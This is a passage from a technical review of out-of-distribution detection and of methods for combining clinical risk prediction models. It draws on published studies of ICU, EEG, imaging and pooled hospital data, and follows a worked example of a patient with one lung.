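Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, found a less consistent relation between novelty and error among 44,837 patients at three Dutch intensive-care units. They trained models to predict death or readmission within a week of discharge and used autoencoders to score how unfamiliar each patient was. At the academic hospital, its own model did worse as the novelty score rose. Models from the other two hospitals did worse overall, but their performance stayed fairly stable as the score rose. Every model did worse for patients above the 99th percentile of novelty, so the score was most useful at the extreme.

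A novelty score can't replace a check against outcomes, as the calibration results show. Among heart-surgery patients at the academic hospital, 2.2% died or were readmitted. The outside model from a hospital that does no heart surgery predicted an average risk of 6.0%, and the one from a hospital with many heart-surgery patients predicted 8.5%. The second model overestimated the risk by more despite having far more relevant training data, perhaps because its hospital and the academic hospital discharge these patients at different stages of recovery.

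Poor predictions for OOD patients can also distort comparisons between hospitals. The standardized mortality ratio divides a unit's observed mortality by its predicted mortality. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* gives the example of a unit with 35% observed mortality and 30% predicted mortality, for a ratio of 1.17.

Suppose a unit treats 950 familiar patients, whose 10% risk of death the model predicts correctly, and 50 unfamiliar patients, whose risk it predicts as 30% when it is really 60%. The unit can expect 125 deaths but the model predicts 110, so the unit's ratio of actual to predicted deaths would be about 1.14 even if its care is no worse than other units'. In the 2026 thesis, Azizmalayeri raises this concern about the poorer predictions for OOD patients. With the models that predict falls, a wrong risk could instead affect which patients get help to prevent a fall.

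### Brain recordings with deliberate errors

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested how much OOD detection improves a clinical prediction. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their main dataset had recordings from more than 2,300 people, divided into two-second segments that a network classified individually as normal or abnormal.

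They made OOD copies of the test segments by introducing plausible technical errors, such as swapped electrodes or the wrong sampling rate. This let them control the size of each error and compare the same segment with and without it. The best detector overall, SITN, uses a generative model to convert a segment into noise and checks whether the noise has the expected distribution. For the largest sampling-rate error, SITN's AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.383 for the classifier's maximum probability. Subtler errors were harder to detect, and SITN's AUROC was 0.754 when only two electrodes were swapped.

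Bomatter and Gouk then withheld predictions for segments that SITN flagged, segments with a low calibrated probability of being classified correctly, or both. The mixed data in the table contain equal numbers of original segments and copies with the largest sampling-rate error.

| Reason for withholding | Original data: coverage | Original data: accuracy | Mixed data: coverage | Mixed data: accuracy |
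|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SITN flag | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Low maximum probability | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The maximum probability helped find ambiguous segments in the original data but was little help with the corrupted segments. SITN did the opposite, so using both made sense.

Bomatter and Gouk set SITN's threshold using only in-distribution data, with a target false-flag rate of 1%. On the test data, SITN flagged 1.5% of the original segments. That rate is close to the target, but it means 50% more false flags than intended.

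The benefit looks large partly because half of the mixed data were corrupted. Judging from the accuracy figures, the classifier was right on about 54.5% of the corrupted segments. If only 2% of segments were corrupted, overall accuracy would fall from 80.5% to 80.0%, which a hospital might never notice. SITN would still be useful for those 2%, and about 58% of the segments it flagged would be corrupted. But Bomatter and Gouk also helped develop SITN, and the corruption was artificial, so its performance on unfamiliar patients needs independent testing.

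### Learning from a few reviewed cases

Doctors' reviews of doubtful cases can improve a detector that is already in use. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with images that arrive one at a time. A doctor diagnoses at most 5% of the images, and each diagnosis shows whether the image falls within the model's intended scope. CHILD stores the network's representation of each reviewed image and uses it to adjust the scores of later images, without retraining the network.

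CHILD chooses images for review by finding the boundary that best separates past scores into a high and a low group. It requests reviews just on the familiar side of that boundary, where an OOD image is most likely to go unnoticed.

CHILD gives lower scores to less familiar images. If a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest reviewed OOD image and 0.6 to the closest reviewed in-distribution image, CHILD takes the difference, 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and subtracts a further 1 because the closest match is above 0.8. It then multiplies the total, −1.3, by 0.08, so the score falls by 0.104. Once a radiologist had reviewed one image of a patient with one lung, CHILD could therefore lower the scores of similar images that arrived later.

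Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on two collections of skin photographs and two of tissue images. With thresholds that falsely flagged 5% of in-distribution images, the best existing method caught an average of 27% of OOD images. Adding CHILD raised this to 40%. Nearly all the improvement came from two of the four collections, and on breast tissue the detection rate rose by less than one percentage point.

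Choosing images carefully for review mattered less than using the reviews to adjust the scores. When Ye and colleagues chose images at random but adjusted the scores in the same way, the detector still caught 37% of OOD images. On colorectal tissue, random selection worked better than careful selection.

The tests used the collections' labels in place of doctors' reviews, so the feedback was immediate and always matched the reference diagnosis. Real reviews may be late or wrong, and a stored mistake would affect every similar image that followed. Changing the score also makes old p-values invalid. A hospital that uses CHILD with a conformal threshold would have to rescore its calibration patients after each change and keep them separate from the reviewed cases.

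### Signs of a useless detector

Several test results should make a hospital reject a detector or go back to choosing a score:

- **It flags OOD patients about as often as ordinary ones.** If the false-flag rate is 5% and the detector flags 6% of patients with a withheld diagnosis, it is hardly better than random numbers for that diagnosis.
- **Larger errors look more familiar.** In the EEG study, the AUROC of a score based on likelihood fell from 0.369 to 0.143 as the sampling-rate error grew. Reversing the score would not have fixed it, because the same score correctly detected a change of reference electrode, with an AUROC above 0.92.
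- **Predictions are no worse for flagged patients.** The comparison should involve patients with similar predicted risks, and enough events to reveal a difference that matters.
- **A much simpler measure does as well.** If counting missing values separates the test groups equally well, the detector may only be recognizing incomplete records. The hospital could use the count instead and save itself the maintenance.
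- **It flags nearly everyone at a new hospital.** This is a useful warning that the hospital differs from the training data, but it doesn't help staff decide which of its patients need a second look.

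## How combining models or data sources changes a prediction

The hospital has flagged the one-lung patient's chest image, so Model B's 99% may be unreliable. The effect on the final prediction depends on how the system combines Model B with Model A. "Combining" can refer to four different procedures, and each affects an OOD patient's prediction differently.

### Four procedures called combining

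Pooling training data means fitting one model to records from several hospitals. It is the only one of the four procedures that can bring an OOD patient inside the training distribution. If another hospital contributed images of a few hundred people with one lung, a retrained Model B could learn that a white side is normal for them. But a model trained on pooled data can also learn differences between hospitals that have nothing to do with disease.

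Data fusion means feeding several types of data, such as vital signs and X-rays, into one model, which returns a single risk estimate. Because the model combines the data internally, an unusual image can change how the model uses the vital signs.

Averaging and stacking combine the outputs of models that have already been trained. In averaging, a person sets the weights, while stacking learns them by training another model. Staff can still look up the separate predictions and see, for example, that model A gave a patient with one lung 10% and model B gave the same patient 99%.

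Updating starts with one model's risk estimate and revises it using the other model's output, as a doctor revises a diagnosis after a test result. This treats model B's output as a test of known accuracy, although nobody has measured its accuracy on people with one lung.

### Three formulas for combining predictions

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities $p_i$, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

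$$p_{\text{linear}}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead:

$$\text{log-odds}(p_{\text{log}})=\sum_i w_i\,\text{log-odds}(p_i)$$

The Bayesian product starts at the base rate $\pi$ and adds the full distance of each model's prediction from it:

$$\text{log-odds}(p_{\text{product}})=\text{log-odds}(\pi)+\sum_i\big[\text{log-odds}(p_i)-\text{log-odds}(\pi)\big]$$

For the one-lung patient, the equal-weight linear pool averages the two probabilities, giving (10% + 99%)/2 = 54.5%. The equal-weight logarithmic pool averages their log-odds, giving (−2.20 + 4.60)/2 = 1.20, which is a probability of 76.8%.

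The product is easier to follow in odds. The base rate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A's odds of 1 to 9 are 2.1 times as high, and B's odds of 99 to 1 are 1,881 times as high. Multiplying the base-rate odds by both factors gives odds of 209 to 1, a probability of 99.5%.

The change on combining is the difference in log-odds between the combined prediction and the prediction from one source alone. The change from A's prediction of 10% is 2.4 for the linear pool, 3.4 for the logarithmic pool and 7.5 for the product. The same two predictions can therefore produce a moderate warning or near certainty, depending on the combining method.

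The product assumes that the sources are independent given the outcome. Among patients who deteriorate, for example, the vital signs must carry no information about the X-ray. This is unlikely to hold on a ward, because a collapsed lung both lowers the oxygen level and whitens the image. Suppose both models give a patient 10%. If their evidence is independent in this sense, the correct answer is 19%, because each model contributes separate evidence that the risk is above the base rate. If B only repeats A's evidence, the correct answer is still 10%. The product gives 19% in both cases, and the two pools give 10%.

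Even with independent sources, the factor of 1,881 would be wrong for the one-lung patient. It means that images like this one are 1,881 times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who stay stable, but B estimated that ratio from data that included nobody with one lung.

### How far one bad source can move the result

The table keeps A at 10% and the base rate at 5%, and varies B's prediction.

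| Model B's prediction | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Bayesian product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 55.0% | 97.1% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 54.5% | 76.8% | 99.5% |
| 5% (the base rate) | 7.5% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

If model A predicts 10%, a linear pool with equal weights keeps the combined prediction between 5% and 55%, whatever model B predicts. A logarithmic pool has no such limit, so the combined prediction approaches 0% or 100% as B's does, whatever A predicts. The product has no limit either, and it gives B twice the weight in log-odds that an equally weighted logarithmic pool does. The lack of a limit is a serious weakness because neural networks can be overconfident about unfamiliar patients.

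The limit also applies when B is right. If the image showed a real lung collapse, the correct risk might be close to 99%, but the linear pool would still give 54.5%, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 60%.

In the third row, B's prediction equals the base rate, so the image did not change its estimate of the risk. The product keeps A's prediction at 10%, which is arguably correct when the other source adds no information. Both pools reduce the 10% by about a quarter.

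Any of these rules can hide disagreement between models. An equally weighted linear pool returns 54.5% whether the two models give 10% and 99% or both give 54.5%, so staff who see only the combined number can't tell whether the models agreed.

### Weights learned from ordinary patients

Stacking estimates the weights from patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. One common form is a logistic regression on the models' log-odds:

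$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\alpha+\beta_A\,\text{log-odds}(p_A)+\beta_B\,\text{log-odds}(p_B)$$

The equal-weight logarithmic pool is the special case in which $\alpha$ is 0 and both $\beta$s are 0.5. In the product, both $\beta$s are 1 and $\alpha$ is 2.94, the negative of the base rate's log-odds. If A and B partly repeat each other, the regression can estimate values in between, so developers don't have to guess how much the sources overlap. They need to fit it on patients who weren't in either model's training data. Otherwise, a model that has overfit its training patients will appear more accurate than it is and get too much weight.

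The fitted weights suit the average patient in the fitting data but may not suit an unusual one. Suppose a hospital fits a linear pool of two models, A and B. For ordinary patients, the average squared difference between the predicted and true risk is 0.010 for A and 0.005 for B. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the best weight for B is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.005) = 67%.

Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has one lung, that the true risk for these patients is 10%, and that B always predicts 99% for them. B's squared error for each of them is 0.79, which raises its average error only from 0.005 to about 0.0058. The best weight for B across all patients falls from 67% to 63%. The best weight for B on the one-lung patients alone is zero, but the pooled prediction for them is 66%.

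A more flexible stacking model could learn to ignore B for such patients, but only if the fitting data included enough of them. Fitting sets are often small. In *INSPECT*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2023) combined a model of CT scans with two models of health records for patients at risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They learned the weights from 1,089 scans, and only 54 of these came from patients who died in hospital within a month. A developer could learn little from 54 deaths about how to weight the sources for people with one lung.

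Using weights from other hospitals is similarly risky. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) tested a form of stacking in simulations with clusters of similar hospitals. The multi-site method did better than stacking on pooled data when the new hospital supplied a small sample of its own patients and hospitals differed moderately or a lot. Without a local sample, it gave no improvement.

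The method performed about as well as stacking on pooled data, or better, at nine of the ten target sites tested. It did best where the training data included a similar site. According to the paper, an unrepresentative local sample can make the method perform worse. For example, a sample of routine admissions would be unrepresentative if the hospital mainly wanted better predictions for its unusual patients.

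### What fusion gains on average

Adding a second type of data often improves predictions for the average patient. Two groups besides Huang and colleagues have reported gains. *MedFuse* (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) added chest X-rays to intensive-care measurements such as heart rate and oxygen level. *Automated Ensemble Multimodal Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Imrie, Denner and colleagues, 2024) combined smartphone photographs of skin lesions with details such as the patient's age and whether the lesion had bled.

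| Data | Prediction | Measure | Best single source tested | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans and health records | Pulmonary embolism | AUROC | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| CT scans and health records | Death in hospital within a month | AUROC | 0.923 | 0.924 |
| Intensive-care measurements and chest X-rays | Death in hospital | AUROC | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Intensive-care measurements and chest X-rays | 25 conditions (average) | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.770 |
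| Skin photographs and patient details | Cancer or not | AUROC | 0.927 | 0.956 |
| Skin photographs and patient details | Which of six diagnoses | Accuracy | 71.6% | 80.6% |

How much a new source improves a prediction depends on whether it contains information that the others lack. CT scans helped to diagnose embolism, which is unsurprising because the diagnoses in the dataset came from radiologists' reports on those scans. But the scans did not improve predictions of death. For pulmonary hypertension within a year, the two models that used patient records scored 0.849 together, and the score fell to 0.843 when Huang and colleagues added the CT model.

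Adding a data source can also improve predictions on average but worsen them for some patients. In tests by Hayat and colleagues, adding the X-ray raised the AUROC from 0.627 to 0.752 for a group of conditions that includes collapsed lungs, and from 0.719 to 0.854 for disorders of the heart's electrical conduction, perhaps because a pacemaker is visible on an X-ray. For strokes and related conditions, the AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.888. For predicting death, the AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.841 in patients over 80 but fell from 0.941 to 0.917 in those aged 18 to 40. Only 11 of the 141 patients in the youngest group died, so that fall could be due to chance.

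The gain in predicting death may also be overstated. According to the paper, the measurements came from the first 48 hours of intensive care, but the image was the last X-ray of the stay. Any X-ray taken after those 48 hours would have given the combined model information that doctors wouldn't have at the time of the prediction.

In all three studies, the test patients came from the same hospitals or image collections as the training patients. The results are good evidence that fusion can improve predictions for patients like those in the training data, but they don't show how it affects predictions for OOD patients.

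### When one model hides which source failed

The three common ways to combine data types are late, early and joint fusion. Late fusion combines the predictions of separate models, so it is the same as averaging or stacking. Early fusion converts each type of data into a fixed list of numbers and trains one model on all the lists. Joint fusion trains the conversion and the final prediction at the same time. Early and joint fusion can learn interactions between data types, which late fusion can't because each model receives only its own data. An example of an interaction is that a white lung is less worrying in someone whose oxygen level is normal.

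This advantage does not always lead to better predictions. On the six skin diagnoses, Imrie and colleagues got 79.0% accuracy from an ensemble of late-fusion models, compared with 75.6% from joint fusion and 74.7% from early fusion. Their best result, 80.6%, came from combining all three methods with the single-source models. In predicting death, Hayat and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.827 from simple early and joint fusion, no real improvement on the 0.825 from the measurements alone. They did better with their own network, a kind of joint fusion that takes in the measurements first and then uses the X-ray to revise its internal summary.

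Early and joint fusion have a drawback for OOD patients because they produce no separate predictions to compare. If a joint model gave the one-lung patient a 90% risk, staff couldn't tell from that number that it came from the image. With late fusion, they could see A's 10% next to B's 99% and know to check the image.

In one of Imrie and colleagues' examples, a model that used only the photograph misclassified a skin cancer as a harmless mole. The joint model classified it correctly, partly because the patient had reported that the lesion bled, hurt and itched. A misleading photograph could also override correct information from the patient. In either case, the user would see only a single diagnosis.

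Given these results, a hospital may lose little accuracy by keeping its models separate. If it prefers a joint model, it should choose one that also works when a source is missing, so that staff can compare its predictions with and without the image. Hayat and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.833 without the X-rays, about the same as a model trained only on the measurements.

### When another hospital's data make a model worse

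Pooling training data seems like the safest form of combination, since a larger and more varied dataset should leave fewer patients outside it. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less* with four public collections of chest X-rays. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both models on images from both collections.

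They divided the test images into four groups, one with and one without the disease at each hospital, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding training data from the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, accuracy in the worst group fell in 51% of comparisons.

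The researchers' explanation is that the models learned to recognize the hospital. In one collection, 6.8% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in another. A model trained on both can therefore lower its average error by identifying where an image came from and giving images from the first collection 5.5 times the odds of pneumonia. But this doesn't help it distinguish patients with pneumonia from patients without it within either hospital. At a third hospital, a scanner similar to the first hospital's could raise the predicted risk for every patient.

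The pattern of errors mostly supports this explanation. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with worse results, accuracy rose for the groups that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the groups it would get wrong. The hospital is also easy to recognize. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from an 8-by-8-pixel square at the centre of the image.

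One remedy is to balance the data by removing images without the disease until the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Of the 47 comparisons in which pooling had hurt performance, balancing improved the pooled model in 45, and in 33 of those the balanced model also beat the single-hospital one. But in 26 of the 61 other comparisons, balancing made the pooled model worse, probably because it discarded useful images.

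Compton and colleagues note that Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that training on data from two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUROC on a test set from both. This is consistent with the later result, because average performance can improve even when predictions for one group get worse.

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found that a breast screening model performed worse after they added outside images to its training data. The model had an AUROC of 0.737 when they trained and tested it on one Canadian screening programme. When they added images of abnormal breasts from two outside collections, the AUROC on the same test images fell to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the model caught fell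 from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

A classifier could identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly (average AUROC 0.9998), even though all the images had been processed the same way. Every outside image in the training data was abnormal, so recognizing its source was enough to classify it. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the model shifted towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

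However, one of the study's results fits this explanation poorly. The study also tested the models on sets that included outside images, again all abnormal. A model that had learned to recognize outside images should have done very well, but the AUROC was only about 0.65. Performance on the Canadian images clearly dropped, but the cause is less certain. The study also used one fixed image encoder, trained only a simple final layer, and did not test adding normal images from elsewhere. Its clearest lesson is to avoid adding only positive cases from another source.

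### Choosing whose data to add

Pooling can also lower performance on tabular data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 hospitals from the eICU database, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

Adding data from other hospitals involves a trade-off between quantity and similarity. If a hospital adds data from three others of the same size, it has four times as many training patients, but its own patients make up a quarter of them. Whether this helps depends on how much the other hospitals differ from it. For one hospital, a model trained on its own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding the three least similar ones lowered it to 0.826. These differences are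 small, and a typical test set of 400 patients would include only a few dozen deaths.

Shen and colleagues measured similarity by training a membership model, as in the heart-valve study. A prediction model from one hospital tended to do worse at another when the membership model could more easily distinguish the two hospitals' patients, but the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the change in performance. A hospital can use a membership model to decide which data to try first, but it still has to test the pooled model on its own patients.

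The best-supported reason to pool data is a shortage of local data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. Although experts had already converted all the records to a common format, training on all three systems instead of only the local one raised the average AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.013, depending on the type of model. For a standard model based on decision trees, pooling raised the AUROC at one system and slightly lowered it at the other two.

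When a system had few patients of its own, however, a model trained at the other two systems usually did better than one trained locally. The local model generally caught up once it was trained on several thousand patients.

Burkhart and colleagues also found that the type of model affected how well it performed at new health systems. The decision-tree model's AUROC fell by an average of 0.079 at a health system where it had not been trained, compared with 0.025 for a model first trained to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a test result or a transfer. A better way of representing patients may therefore provide some of the benefit that hospitals hope to get from pooling.

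Pooling can help more when a single hospital's data have a specific flaw, as it did in the lymphoma study by Syrykh and colleagues.

The hospital would pool data for Model B to obtain images of people with one lung, not to raise the model's average performance. It should ask for images of both one-lung patients who stayed stable and those who deteriorated, along with ordinary images from the same scanners. If every one-lung image came from a surgical centre where most of these patients recovered well, Model B could learn to associate that centre's scanner with low risk and still make a wrong prediction for the next one-lung patient on the hospital's own ward.

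## Finding out why a combined prediction changed sharply

Model A gives the one-lung patient a 10% risk of deteriorating, and the equal-weight logarithmic pool of A and B gives 76.8%. Staff need to find out whether the X-ray added real information or whether B's estimate reflects only the old surgery before they act on the higher number.

### A large change can be correct

Hospitals add a second source to change some predictions, so a large change is not itself an error. Suppose 100 patients have the same vital signs and laboratory values as this patient, and ten of them deteriorate. Four of the 100 have a white lung on their X-ray, and three of those four deteriorate. The correct risk is then 10% for the whole group and 75% for the four with a white lung.

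This is an example of the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and the estimated risk depends on which group a model uses. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) collects older studies in which different scores disagreed about the same patients. In one, two estimates of breast cancer risk for 491 women had a correlation of only 0.55.

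Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured how much individuals' predicted risks change when a model uses more information. They started with the predictors in QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, and added more medical conditions, use of health services, calendar year and region. They also filled in missing values with individual estimates instead of averages. Among women with an original risk of 9–10%, the middle 95% of new risks ran from 4.4% to 16.3%. In log-odds, the changes in that range run from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.6.

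The models' ability to rank patients hardly changed. Harrell's C, a version of AUROC that accounts for when events happen, stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. Calendar year had the largest effect on individual patients' predicted risks, because cardiovascular disease became less common during the study. If that decline was real, many of the changes in predicted risk were corrections.

### A procedure for one patient

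1. Keep each source's own prediction, with the model version and a list of any inputs that the software filled in.
2. Compute the change on combining in log-odds.
3. Compare its size with the changes for held-out in-distribution patients.
4. Remove one source at a time and recompute the prediction.
5. Run the novelty check on each source's data, then on the data from all the sources together.

The studies in this section support some of these steps separately, but none tested the whole procedure. The guidance on interpreting the results together is inferred from the individual steps. A hospital should therefore try the procedure on past cases with known outcomes before relying on it.

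### Comparing the change with ordinary patients

For the one-lung patient, combining the models changed the predicted log-odds by 3.4. With an equal-weight logarithmic pool of two models, the change is always half the gap between their log-odds.

To judge whether a change of 3.4 is unusual, the hospital computes the same change for 1,000 in-distribution patients whose records were not used to fit the models or the weights. The figures in this table are invented.

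| Size of the change in log-odds, up or down | Ordinary patients with a change at least this large |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 420 of 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 150 of 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 30 of 1,000 |
| 3.0 | 8 of 1,000 |
| 3.4 | 4 of 1,000 |

The conformal p-value is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005, so the change is rare among ordinary patients but not necessarily wrong. If three of those four patients had a collapsed lung and deteriorated, B's large changes were usually right for ordinary patients, although four cases are too few to be sure. Comparing the patient only with people to whom A gave a similar risk would be fairer, but it leaves fewer patients to compare.

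The size of a change in log-odds also doesn't show whether the change matters for treatment. A rise from 0.1% to 2.9% is also a change of 3.4, but it may not affect care, so the hospital should record whether the combined prediction crosses a threshold for action.

### Removing one source at a time

Removing one model at a time is more useful with three or more models, because with only two it leaves the other model's prediction, which staff already have. Suppose a third model, C, uses the nursing notes and gives the patient a 15% risk. The equal-weight logarithmic pool of all three models gives 55.5%. Without A it gives 80.7%, without C 76.8%, and without B 12.3%, so the combined prediction is high mainly because of B.

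Removing one source at a time can miss the influence of two sources that agree. If source A gives 10% and two image models each give 99%, the combined prediction is 91.1%. Removing either image model lowers it only to 76.8%, but removing both lowers it to 10%. When several sources use similar data, the hospital should also remove them as a group.

How the hospital removes a source depends on how the system combines sources. In a pool, the hospital drops the source and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. In the Bayesian product, it sets the source's prediction to the base rate. A joint model has to be able to work without the X-ray, because replacing the X-ray with a blank image may create a new OOD input.

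Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, developed a model that can leave out a source exactly, without retraining or filling in a value. For each case, they measure the source's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no outcome with a risk of $p$ using all the sources and $q$ without one of them, it is

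$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For the one-lung patient, this formula gives 1.25 for removing B from the two-model pool and 0.53 for removing A, so B's share of the total is 70%. Tenali and colleagues call this share credibility, but here it only measures influence. B's share is higher because removing B changes the prediction more, which would be true whether B was right or wrong. Their method also learns to give corrupted sources less influence, but they tested it on deliberately corrupted data, not on patients.

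### Checking the sources separately and together

The separate novelty checks show whether either model received unfamiliar data. A joint check can also detect inputs that are each familiar but rarely occur together. A white lung is common in patients with a collapsed lung, and a normal oxygen level is common on any ward, but few patients have both. The joint check should use the models' input data or internal representations, because a check that used only the two predicted risks would largely repeat the comparison of changes.

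Three independent checks at a threshold of 0.05 would flag $1-0.95^3=14\%$ of ordinary patients. The joint check shares data with the other two, so the true share will differ, but it can't exceed 15%. Lowering each threshold to 0.0167 keeps that share to at most 5%. B's image has a p-value of 0.011, so the hospital would still flag it.

The predictions alone can't always show which source is wrong. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (Geng, 2026) simulated cases with three scores for the same event. In some, one score pointed towards the event, one pointed away from it and one was close to zero, in random order. This pattern was equally likely whether or not the event happened, so no rule using only the scores could be right more than half the time on average. To resolve such a conflict, a hospital needs other evidence, such as a novelty score or the patient's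 surgical history.

### Seven possible causes

More than one of these causes can contribute to the same change.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Real new information | Repeat the measurement, or ask a clinician to examine the original data | The clinician confirms a finding that the other source couldn't record |
| The same information counted twice | Look for copied data, remove it from one source and recompute | That source's prediction moves back towards the base rate |
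| Differing calibration | Recalibrate each source on recent patients and recompute | The change shrinks |
| A missing input filled in | Recompute with a range of plausible values | The change depends heavily on the value |
| A hospital-specific shortcut | Compare changes between scanners for patients with the same outcome, and hide labels or borders on the image | The change follows the scanner or disappears when the marks do |
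| Extrapolation by one source | Run that source's novelty check and remove the source | The source is OOD, and removing it reverses most of the change |
| Chance variation on refitting | Refit the models on resampled patients and recompute | The size of the change varies widely |

The tests for double counting, calibration and shortcuts follow from how the models work, not from trials on individual patients.

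If Model C's notes quoted the radiologist's report on the same X-ray that B uses, the Bayesian product would count one finding as two separate pieces of evidence. Deleting the quotation and rerunning C would reveal the double counting.

Suppose only 80% of the ordinary patients to whom B gives a risk of about 99% deteriorate. Replacing B's 99% with 80% lowers the pooled risk from 76.8% to 40%, and the change in log-odds from 3.4 to 1.8. Poor calibration would then explain almost half the change. But the correction is based on ordinary patients, so 80% may also be wrong for someone with one lung.

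A missing value can be tested in the same way. Suppose the software filled in a temperature of 37 °C for A, and each extra degree adds 0.5 to A's log-odds. If the real temperature was 40 °C, A's log-odds should have been 1.5 higher, and the change on combining would be about 2.65. The missing temperature could therefore explain some of the change, but not most. Pate and colleagues made a similar comparison. The QRISK calculator replaces some missing values with an average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, so they ran the same model with these averages and again with individual estimates.

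### How far risks move on refitting

If the developers had trained the models on a different sample of similar patients, this patient's risk would have been different too. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend measuring this variation whenever developers build a model. The developers draw at least 200 random samples from the training patients, with replacement and of the same size as the original. They repeat the entire model-building process on each sample and use every new model to predict the original patients' risks. For a patient with an original risk of $p$ and refitted risks $p_1,\dots,p_R$, the average difference is

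$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|p_r-p|.$$

Riley and Collins tried this with records from 40,830 people who had had a heart attack. With all the patients, refitting a logistic regression changed its predictions of death within 30 days by an average of 0.27 percentage points. With a random subset of 300, the average change was 3 points, and a person with an original risk of 50% could get a refitted risk from 10% to 80%. Even with 752 patients, which met their minimum sample size, people with an original risk of 40% had refitted risks from about 20% to 60%.

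The average difference also depended on the method. On the same 752 patients, it was 4.7 points for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) with the software's default settings. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced it to 1.9 points.

Neural networks trained on the same patients can predict different risks for the same person. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 networks to predict death on MIMIC-III, changing only the random seed. The networks' AUROCs were nearly identical, with a mean of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003, but their predicted risks for some patients differed by up to 57.5 percentage points. When each network's threshold was set to catch 70% of deaths, some patients were above the threshold for some networks and below it for others.

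More recently, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, they trained 50 copies of each network, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of the images in one test of blood cells and 50% in one test of breast ultrasound. All 50 copies gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, so agreement didn't guarantee a correct answer.

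More training data reduces chance variation in predictions but does little to reduce the variation caused by differences in how developers build models. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions for the same 100 patients from 59,400 models trained to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was cancerous. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000.

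They then also varied the model type, the measurement definitions, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients. With 10,000 training patients, the average span was now 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. The average AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93. The larger training sets were synthetic, but the test patients were real.

Refitting on resampled patients tests only part of the uncertainty. If combining the models still changes the prediction sharply in every refit, chance variation in the training sample probably doesn't explain the change, but a different design might have given a different result.

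The hospital should also check whether the range crosses its threshold for action. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with an original risk of 20% had refitted risks between 10% and 30%. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so the child was classified as high risk throughout the range.

For the one-lung patient, the five copies of Model B gave risks between 98.5% and 99.5%. Pooling each copy with A gives between 73% and 82%, a change of 3.2 to 3.7 in log-odds. The change is large for all five copies, so the random starting weights did not cause it. To test whether the training sample did, the hospital would have to retrain A and B on resampled patients and refit any learned pooling weights.

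### When an update changed the prediction

A combined prediction can also change because the developers replaced one of the models. The hospital can test for this by rerunning the old version on the same inputs. If most patients' predictions changed on the day of the update, the new version is a more likely cause than something specific to one patient.

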